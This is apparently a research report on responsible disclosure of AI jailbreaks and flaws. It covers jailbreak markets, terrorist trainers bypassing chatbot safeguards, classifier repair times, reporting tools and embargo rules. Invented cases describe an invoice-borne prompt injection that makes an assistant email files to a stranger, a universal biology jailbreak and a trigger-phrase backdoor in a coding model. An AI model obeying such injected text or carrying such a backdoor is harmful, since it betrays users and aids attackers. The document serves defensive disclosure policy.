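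Even if Trim used Pliny's copy, it may not have mattered much, because he was teaching people to jailbreak Opus three months before Fable 5 existed. Maor considers the leak enormously important because he thinks Fable's prohibitions come mainly from its system prompt. But Anthropic says Fable's main protection comes from separate classifiers. Trim's tool also ran on Opus, not Fable, and Maor doesn't identify any victims of it.

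Trim's tutorial shows more clearly how criminals learn. He wrote it to build a reputation, and another forum user replied in detail, confirming his methods. Shevlane and Dafoe list this kind of sharing among attackers as a reason that withholding a publication may achieve little. But sharing can also make publication more harmful, because one criminal who reads a public post can pass it on to hundreds of others.

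ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) describes some of this trade a week after Fable 5's launch. The security company's researchers found people offering jailbreaks for nearly every major model, and one forum user who said such prompts sold cheaply on the messaging service Telegram. They found nobody on Telegram offering a jailbreak for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The person who claimed to have extracted the Fable 5 prompt also shared what he said was a complete jailbreak, but ZeroFox did not report testing it. These findings are evidence of demand, and sellers in such markets have an incentive to exaggerate.

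In at least one case, a jailbroken model helped with crimes. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a lone Russian-speaking fraudster who used a jailbroken Gemini from September 2025 to write posts for a political channel with about 17,000 subscribers, manage stolen account keys and guess victims' passwords. Trend Micro links the harm to a jailbreak, but not to a published demonstration.

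### Boko Haram

The most detailed evidence of terrorist use comes from 57 interviews that Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy conducted with 27 former members of Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group in Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the interviewees said that both main factions had used chatbots from several companies to plan attacks, repair weapons and improve explosives. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that the factions set up AI teams of five to 20 people.

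The former members said that foreign trainers, some with links to Islamic State, visited repeatedly between 2023 and 2025 and taught them to get around safeguards. One session brought together 30 to 50 commanders and selected fighters. The trainers also provided laptops, set up accounts and gave advice afterwards when a chatbot refused a request. "Boys that have received extensive training bypass the restrictions," one former commander told Juelich.

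The accounts don't cover where the trainers learned to jailbreak chatbots, which could have been from public posts, their own experiments or other militants. The trainers gave Boko Haram's commanders so much personal support that the commanders didn't need to find or understand a published jailbreak. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the trainers moved the commanders into the zone where such knowledge is useful.

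Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or test whether the same methods work on current models. She does not claim that AI enabled attacks that could not otherwise have happened, and some of the requests were for general information that a search engine might have supplied. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reasonably cite the group as a reason to repair jailbreaks urgently, but the case does not prove that publishing jailbreaks makes terrorists more capable.

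### How quickly can a company block a jailbreak?

The most useful figures come from Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from attacks by hired and volunteer testers and split them into an older and a newer half. It had a language model write variations on the older attacks, then trained a classifier on those variations. The share of newer attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%.

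Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. Anthropic expected to handle many jailbreaks this way in one to ten days, but to need weeks or months for attacks that exposed a more basic weakness. The new classifier also blocked 21.5% of the questions in one general biology set, up from 17.9%.

These results suggest that defenders can learn something general from a jailbreak and don't have to block each prompt separately. They are weaker evidence about attackers who know that the classifier has changed and adapt to it. The experiment is also not evidence for publishing jailbreaks rather than reporting them privately, because Anthropic could have trained on the same prompts whether people emailed them or posted them on X.

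Anthropic predicted that a highly effective universal jailbreak for its protected models would be publicly available on at most 10 to 20 percent of days, or roughly 36 to 73 days a year. The company thought this acceptable because it expected an amateur building a weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so each fix would interrupt the work. It acknowledged that someone might instead get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without further help.

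Nobody outside the company can check how accurate the prediction was. The new classifier for Fable 5 in June 2026 took less than three weeks, but it followed a private report and a government order.

### Did publicity or the private report bring the repair?

Dated records of repairs are easier to find for prompt injections and software bugs than for jailbreaks. In April 2023 Rehberger told OpenAI that hostile text could make ChatGPT leak a user's conversation. OpenAI had not fixed the flaw when he published his findings in December, but it introduced a partial fix about a week later. In January 2025 the security company Aim Labs privately reported a similar leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Microsoft had fixed it by May, and Aim Labs published its findings in June.

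| Flaw | Private warning before publication | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktron's route into OpenAI's code | 50 days | About 14 hours after the report |
| Copilot data leak | About five months | About four months after the report |
| ChatGPT data leak | About eight months | Partial, about a week after publication |
| Rehberger's takeover of Devin | More than 120 days | None confirmed before publication |
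| Mindgard's bug in Cursor | Seven months | None when Mindgard last wrote |

In the Hacktron and Copilot cases, the private report was enough to get a fix, and publication came too late to affect it. In the ChatGPT case, publicity probably did make the difference, since a partial fix came after a week of public attention, when eight months of private warning had produced none. The Cursor case shows that a company can also resist public pressure.

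Five cases are too few to show how often each outcome happens, and the severity of the flaws varied greatly. OpenAI would presumably have hurried to keep strangers out of its code no matter what Hacktron planned to publish.

The effects of private reporting and publication are also hard to separate, because a private report with a deadline is also a threat to publish. Jailbreak reports rarely put this pressure on developers, because they have no customary deadline and a finder bound by a bounty's non-disclosure agreement can't credibly threaten to publish.

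### What defenders get from public jailbreaks

Anthropic's safeguards report contains some indirect evidence that open posting helps. The company considers how widely known a jailbreak is when deciding how to respond, and it pays contractors to watch public forums and black markets for new ones. It also argues that an attacker is unlikely to find a powerful jailbreak long before everyone else does, partly because other people look for jailbreaks and post them publicly. Anthropic's case that its model is safe therefore relies a little on public posting, although the company would presumably prefer to receive these reports privately.

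Known jailbreaks are also useful as tests. Before releasing a new classifier, Anthropic applied a variety of them to 25 harmful biology questions, producing about 10,000 examples, and the classifier blocked 99.7%. A smaller company without a bounty programme would have to rely much more on published attacks for such a test. However, developers can share dangerous examples privately, so attacks don't have to be published to be used in tests.

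The larger benefit of public demonstrations may have been the pressure they put on companies to improve their safeguards. Anthropic writes that when it committed to stronger safeguards, universal jailbreaks were widely accessible and almost anyone could use them. Years of public jailbreaks had made the weakness impossible to deny, and private emails to companies would probably not have had the same effect. But Anthropic was also worried about what more capable models might do, so outsiders can't tell how much it would have strengthened its safeguards anyway.

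That pressure came from many demonstrations over several years, most of them involving models that could give an attacker little serious help. Publishing one more working prompt for a much more capable model may not do as much good. A credible statement that such a prompt exists, with results that outsiders can check under supervision, might create nearly as much pressure as publishing it, with less risk.

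### Open-weight models

Most of the benefits described so far depend on a company that can change the model for everyone, so they largely disappear for open-weight models. Attackers may not need a jailbreak to misuse these models.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026), a study of cybercrime communities, notes that open-weight models have weaker safeguards and are more prone to abuse. It cites research finding that groups that produce child sexual abuse material retrain models to remove restrictions. A published jailbreak prompt is of little use to such groups. A beginner who can't retrain a model would gain more from the prompt, and more still from a model with its safeguards already removed.

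Open-weight models also limit what repairs to hosted ones can achieve. Trim's tutorial recommended other models for when Claude refused, including GLM-5 running without restrictions on a rented computer. If a criminal can get equally useful answers from an open-weight model, blocking his Claude jailbreak inconveniences him without protecting anyone. The repair matters much more when the hosted model can do something that no open-weight model can, so publishing the jailbreak before the repair is also much worse in that case.

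Company threat reports contain almost no information about the misuse of models that people run on their own computers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can study conversations and ban accounts on their own services, but nobody has a comparable record of what people ask a model locally. If published jailbreaks, or the fixes for them, drove criminals from hosted models to open-weight ones, the companies might see misuse fall while the total stayed the same.

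### The records that would settle it

Judging whether publishing a jailbreak did harm requires knowing how many people used it before and after, what they asked for, and whether the answers gave them anything they couldn't have got elsewhere. Suppose a company's logs show five accounts using a jailbreak in the week before someone posts it and 500 in the week after. Most of the new users will probably be curious people asking for something silly, but if two of them get real help with a serious crime, those two cases matter more than all the others.

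Whether publication helped also depends on who the five earlier users were. If they were criminals and the post led the company to block them, publication may have prevented more harm than it caused. A private report would have been better if they were the finder and four friends. An outsider who sees only the public post can't tell which was the case, and neither can a journalist who later finds the same prompt on a criminal forum.

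Companies that host AI models have at least some of the necessary logs, but the logs contain private conversations, and detailed figures could show attackers what the companies fail to detect. Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from releasing the logs. The bounties' non-disclosure agreements stop finders from supplying the missing information.

Even with complete logs, comparisons could mislead because finders decide what to publish, and careful ones withhold the most dangerous jailbreaks, as Pliny did in July. Published jailbreaks might then look fairly harmless only because the worst ones never appeared. To avoid this bias, a bounty programme could divide finders at random into two halves. For jailbreaks it had already blocked, it could let one half publish a general description at once and ask the other to wait six months, then compare how many new attempts followed.

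Independent researchers could collect part of the evidence without any company's help. Anyone can note the day a jailbreak becomes public, try it regularly on a harmless request, and record when it stops working. That would show how quickly companies respond to publication, although the researcher might lose an account for testing. Response times for privately reported jailbreaks would have to come from the companies or from finders who are free to discuss them.

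## What rules have been proposed for independent researchers?

Several groups have written rules for reporting and publishing AI flaws. Most ask researchers to write a report that others can check, tell everyone who could repair the flaw, leave out details that would mainly help attackers, and wait a limited time before publishing. They also ask companies to accept reports about more than security bugs and to promise not to sue people who follow the rules. The groups disagree about how long researchers should wait, who can end the wait, and whether researchers must give their names. All the proposals are recent, and nobody has shown that any of them makes AI systems safer.

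### A standard report and a place to send it

The 2024 safe-harbour proposal dealt mainly with researchers' legal position and their access to models. A year later, Longpre and a larger group addressed what should happen after someone finds a flaw. Their paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 authors, including academics, lawyers and people from Google, Microsoft and HackerOne.

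Longpre and Appel propose in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that researchers fill in a standard form. The form would include which system has the flaw, when the researcher saw it, how to reproduce it and which of the company's policies it violates. For a flaw in a model's answers, the researcher should also report how often the bad answer appears. If a researcher reported that an attack worked in 12 of 20 attempts, the company's staff would know what to expect when they try it.

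Companies would have to accept reports about safety and trustworthiness as well as security, publish rules for testing, and promise not to take legal action against researchers without evidence that they broke those rules. They would also have to let people report flaws anonymously and stay in contact with them while engineers reproduced the flaw. Longpre and Appel point out that many companies offer only an email address, which is poorly suited to both anonymous reporting and follow-up.

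A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who could help, which could include the supplier of the training data, the model's developer, the site that hosts the model, the makers of apps that use it and government agencies. After a delay, the centre would also tell the public. For sensitive flaws, it would set the length of the delay and handle requests for more time.

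In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets sum up the attitude they want as "default to disclosure". Both co-wrote the 2025 paper, and their employer sells the kind of programme the paper recommends. Most of their co-authors don't have that financial interest.

### FLARE-AI

Some of the same people have since built a reporting tool. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) begins by comparing 12 reporting systems from AI developers, security agencies and databases of AI incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, although recipients said they needed to know this to decide what to handle first. Reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more, according to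 Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*.

FLARE-AI replaces those forms with a single one in eight steps. It opens with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already harmed someone?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If someone answers "yes" to the question about abuse material, the normal process ends and the site directs them to the proper authorities, because even sending such material as evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions come next. For example, someone reporting a jailbreak gets questions about what an attacker would need, but someone reporting an accident doesn't.

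The middle steps cover the affected system, the harm, the flaw and the evidence. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. In the last step, the reporter downloads the finished report and chooses who should get it from a list with the likely recipients already ticked. The site doesn't keep a copy by default, and contact details are optional. The designers changed the label "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the original sounded like an admission of wrongdoing by the reporter.

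Researchers can send their reports to CERT/CC. Its staff review each report and, if they think it warrants action, contact the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also give the flaw a CVE number, publish a notice, and check whether other companies have the same weakness. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project and works at the institute that runs CERT/CC, says the person who spots a problem in one product usually isn't checking for it elsewhere.

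There is little evidence yet about how well the tool works. The team consulted 49 experts in the summer of 2025 and had security researchers use early versions to report real flaws they had found earlier. These testers found some terms confusing and some questions lacking an "unknown" option, and the team fixed both problems. Longpre and colleagues did not measure whether the tool leads more people to report flaws or companies to handle them faster, leaving that to future work. When the tool came out on 1 July 2026, it was still a demo that could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

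A better form also doesn't guarantee a reply. The link to CERT/CC is probably the most valuable part of FLARE-AI for someone whose report gets only an automated message, as Barton-Cooper's did, because CERT/CC can publish a notice even if the company doesn't respond.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave concentrate on jailbreaks, and they want AI developers to make four changes now:

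- Non-disclosure agreements should cover only full prompts and harmful answers. Once a company has fixed the jailbreak or a set period has passed, the finder could describe it in general terms. The finder could also tell governments and other affected companies.
- Each developer should publish its standard for grading jailbreaks, in enough detail for an outside expert to apply it. Ideally, finders could appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled that expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and it would count in published statistics.
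- Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover both cyberattacks and weapons.
- Developers should routinely share jailbreaks and defences with each other.

Companies have begun to do some of this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, announced an agreement to share such information in March 2025. It also has a framework that rates cyber jailbreaks by what they unlock and how easily someone could use it. Outsiders can't tell how much the companies share, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave also ask them to publish that.

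In the longer run, they want an independent clearinghouse to take over most of the work. A researcher would prove their identity and submit a jailbreak. Outside specialists would check whether the model's answers were dangerous, and the clearinghouse would alert all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After an embargo, it would help the researcher publish with credit and pay a bounty from money the companies contributed. It would also publish figures on how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long fixes take. Those figures would supply some of the missing evidence on whether private reports work.

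Barton-Cooper and Gleave would still have researchers sign an agreement, but a narrower one. They quote Moussouris, who asks why anyone would sign one at all, especially when the company may not pay. Her objection is stronger for ordinary bugs than for jailbreak prompts that should stay secret even after a fix.

### What Transluce promises

Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems and one of the assessors OpenAI has given access, has written rules for its own work. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026) divides flaws into two groups.

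A "security vulnerability" is something that nearly everyone agrees is wrong, that could soon help an attacker do real harm, and that has a specific, workable fix. Ordinary software bugs usually qualify, as do a few of the worst safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer about a vulnerability first. It then publishes within 60 days if the system is already public, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making an honest effort to fix the flaw. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same problem.

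Transluce classes most other problems with how a model behaves as "behavioral flaws", including flattery, deception and bad responses to people in mental distress. It decides case by case whether to warn the developer about these, considering whether a fix exists, whether the developer would make it before publication, and whether withholding the finding until then would help or hurt the public.

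This distinction makes sense because a parent choosing a chatbot benefits from knowing that one handles talk of self-harm badly, while an attacker learns almost nothing from it. Waiting sixty days to publish would mainly protect the company. But Transluce also lists the sexual grooming of minors as a behavioural flaw, and an abuser might learn something from a detailed report of it. Someone using the policy still has to consider how much detail to give, whichever group a flaw falls into.

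Transluce allows itself several exceptions. It may permanently withhold details that would mostly help attackers, especially when a model has open weights and nobody can fix the copies. It may withhold some working attacks so that it can later test whether a company fixed the weakness or only blocked the examples it received. It may also give no warning to a company that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This last exception gives companies a practical reason to offer legal protection, because they may not hear about a flaw early without it.

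### Could an amateur follow the same rules?

Transluce wrote its policy to meet AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for independent testing of AI systems. The standard requires testers to publish a disclosure policy and follow it. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the forum's founding members are all organisations, including Transluce, METR and the research institute RAND, and the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's main provisions.

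An amateur could adopt most of the disclosure policy in an afternoon by promising, on a free web page, to tell the developer first, publish after 60 days and leave out dangerous details. A company that received a report from the amateur could then see what they planned to do, and the page might help show good faith in a dispute.

Applying the policy is harder, because someone has to judge how much a jailbreak would help an attacker. SecureBio, a forum member that tests models' biological abilities, checks its reports against a list of topics that models should refuse to discuss, and may also consult academics, civil society groups and governments. A hobbyist who isn't a biologist can't judge this well and usually has nobody to ask.

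The rest of AEF-1 suits amateurs even less. It calls for enough computing power, time and access to the model, and for control over the methods and findings (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). SecureBio gets models before their release and asks for versions without safety filters. An amateur can meet the minimum, the ability to ask a model any question, by opening an account, but the company can close that account.

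Adan and colleagues argue that AEF-1 assumes testers already have access. They examined 12 projects that tested AI systems for use in Africa and found that people who designed their own tests but depended on someone else's computers or model access had at most partial independence. A hobbyist with an ordinary account is in much the same position. Open-weight models can remove this dependence, but only for someone whose computer can run them.

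Amateurs can adopt some simple practices from professionals. SecureBio discloses who funded its work, which version of a model it tested, and whether anything it removed affects the conclusions. A blog post that included these three facts would be easier to trust than most screenshots.

### What could go wrong with a clearinghouse?

A clearinghouse would be an obvious target for thieves because it would hold working attacks on many companies' models, including attacks on flaws that had not been fixed. Longpre and colleagues raise this risk and reduce it by not storing reports on FLARE-AI's servers. The risk then passes to the recipients, who have to keep what they receive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would probably hold more, because they suggest it could host shared collections of attacks for training defences.

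The clearinghouse could still collect less. Child-safety experts advised the FLARE-AI team to separate a cleaned-up report about the model from the illegal evidence, which would go only to the proper authorities. The same separation would work for reports about weapons. The companies need the jailbreak, but only a few specialists need to see the model's answer, and they could often reproduce it themselves under secure conditions. If companies can block a jailbreak within days, the clearinghouse could also delete the original prompt fairly soon, though it would then have less material for testing later models.

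Telling governments at the same time as companies creates a different danger, because a company that fears an order like the one against Fable 5 has less reason to cooperate. Governments do need to know about serious jailbreaks, but the alert should include the specialists' assessment, even if that takes a few more days.

Identity checks would exclude some of the most active jailbreakers. Pliny the Liberator works under a pseudonym, and so do many people who fear losing an account or a job. A clearinghouse does need to know whom it pays and who receives dangerous material, but it could accept anonymous reports and ask for a name only when someone wants money or access to other people's findings. Spam would increase, as it already has in software bug reporting, but a report that includes a working attack is fairly quick to check.

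Companies might also ignore the arrangement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that FLARE-AI depends on developers choosing to take part, and the same is true of their clearinghouse. A new European standard requires organisations that develop or run AI systems to publish a disclosure policy, according to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*. The standard is not binding, though regulators and large customers may come to expect compliance. Even then, a company could publish a good policy and still not respond to reports. Published data on repair times would put more pressure on companies, provided the data also covered those that refused to join.

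If the companies fund the bounties, they could threaten to stop paying when the clearinghouse publishes something embarrassing. SecureBio refuses any funding that depends on its results. A clearinghouse would need a similar rule and, preferably, several years of funding in advance.

### Four questions, three invented cases

A researcher who followed any of these proposals would end up asking much the same questions. Can anyone fix the flaw? Who else has it? How much uplift would the details give an attacker? Has the maker answered? The three cases below are invented:

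| Question | Prompt injection in an accounting assistant | Biology jailbreak that works on four companies' models | Backdoor in an open-weight coding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone fix it? | Yes, by limiting what the assistant may send | Probably, though variations may still work | Only in new copies |
| Who else has it? | Perhaps makers of similar assistants | All four developers | Everyone who runs the model or built on it |
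| How much uplift? | Enough to steal a customer's files | Possibly a great deal | More people could trigger the backdoor |
| Has the maker answered? | No | Three have, one hasn't | Yes, and it has replaced the file |

In the accounting case, a hobbyist finds that text hidden in an invoice makes the assistant email a customer's other invoices to a stranger. The proposals give nearly the same advice: he should tell the company what the attack does, how often it works, and when he will publish. He could also alert CERT/CC through FLARE-AI, and CERT/CC might find the same weakness in other assistants. Transluce would call this a security vulnerability, because the company can make its product ask before sending files even if the underlying model remains easy to fool. If nobody has replied after 60 days, he should publish a warning and advise customers to disconnect the assistant from their email.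 He can leave out the hidden text, since customers don't need it to protect themselves.

In the biology case, the finder shouldn't publish the prompt, and she should send the models' answers only to people who need them. FLARE-AI doesn't yet help her much with this. Its opening questions single out child abuse material but not weapons instructions, so she has to remember to leave the instructions out of her report. She also can't judge the uplift by herself, which makes this the best case for Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse. Its specialists could assess the answers, and all four companies would learn of the problem at the same time.

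If she found the jailbreak through one company's private bounty, the current terms might forbid her to warn the other three companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose changing those terms. Transluce accepts that an agreement it has signed can override its policy, so she would have to read the terms before starting work.

By day 60, three companies have blocked the jailbreak and the fourth still hasn't replied. Waiting longer would reward the fourth company for its silence, but publishing full details would endanger strangers. She could publish a short statement saying that a universal biology jailbreak affected four companies, three fixed it, and one never answered. Attackers would learn little from this, because they can already assume that such jailbreaks exist. She might still withhold the fourth company's name for a while, since naming it would tell attackers where to look.

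In the backdoor case, a hobbyist notices that a popular coding model writes insecure login pages whenever a request contains a certain phrase. The maker has already replaced the file and can do nothing more. Waiting another 60 days would only leave people using the old copies, so she should publish the model's name and the affected version immediately. Whether to publish the phrase is harder to decide. Whoever planted the backdoor already knows it, but publishing it would let others use it against anyone who hasn't switched. Operators who can't switch quickly need the phrase to filter it out, and she or a coordinator could give it to them privately first.

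Longpre and Appel's centre would be the most useful here, because it would reach model-sharing sites and data suppliers as well as the developer. A site could warn people who open the model's page, and a data supplier could remove the planted text before someone trains another model on it. FLARE-AI does not yet cover flaws that spread from one model to another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote mainly about jailbreaks that companies can fix, so their proposal would do little to help this hobbyist.

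Reporting rules can work when a researcher finds a backdoor, but they come too late if the researcher plants one and uploads the model as a demonstration, as Mithril did with PoisonGPT. To cover that case, companies and model-sharing sites would need testing rules that apply before anything goes online.

### Who decides when the wait is over?

The proposals differ most over who can end an embargo. Transluce keeps that decision for itself in most cases. Longpre and Appel would let a coordination centre set the delay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have a clearinghouse allow "reasonable time to fix", without specifying a number of days.

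A coordinator might know things that a single finder doesn't, such as that one of the affected companies needs another week or that attackers have begun using the flaw. But it also has to stay on good terms with the companies, and each request for more time will sound reasonable by itself. It could end up waiting for a fix however long that takes, as CERT/CC did in its early years. CNAS's plan for government agencies to authorise disclosure carries the same risk.

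Barton-Cooper and Gleave's terms for non-disclosure agreements would let a finder publish a general description after a fix or after a set period, so a company couldn't prevent publication by doing nothing. This is a good protection, but it only works if someone sets the period in advance. Sixty days is a sensible starting point for a flaw in a hosted model, though that is too long if attackers are already using the flaw. No waiting period would make it safe to publish a prompt that gets a model to explain how to build a weapon.

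A coordinator could also adopt Project Zero's practice of announcing reports early. For a jailbreak, the notice could name the company and the deadline but leave out the subject and the model. The public would then know about the report and could see if the deadline passed without an explanation. The finder should be free to publish a general statement at the deadline even if the coordinator has also stopped answering.
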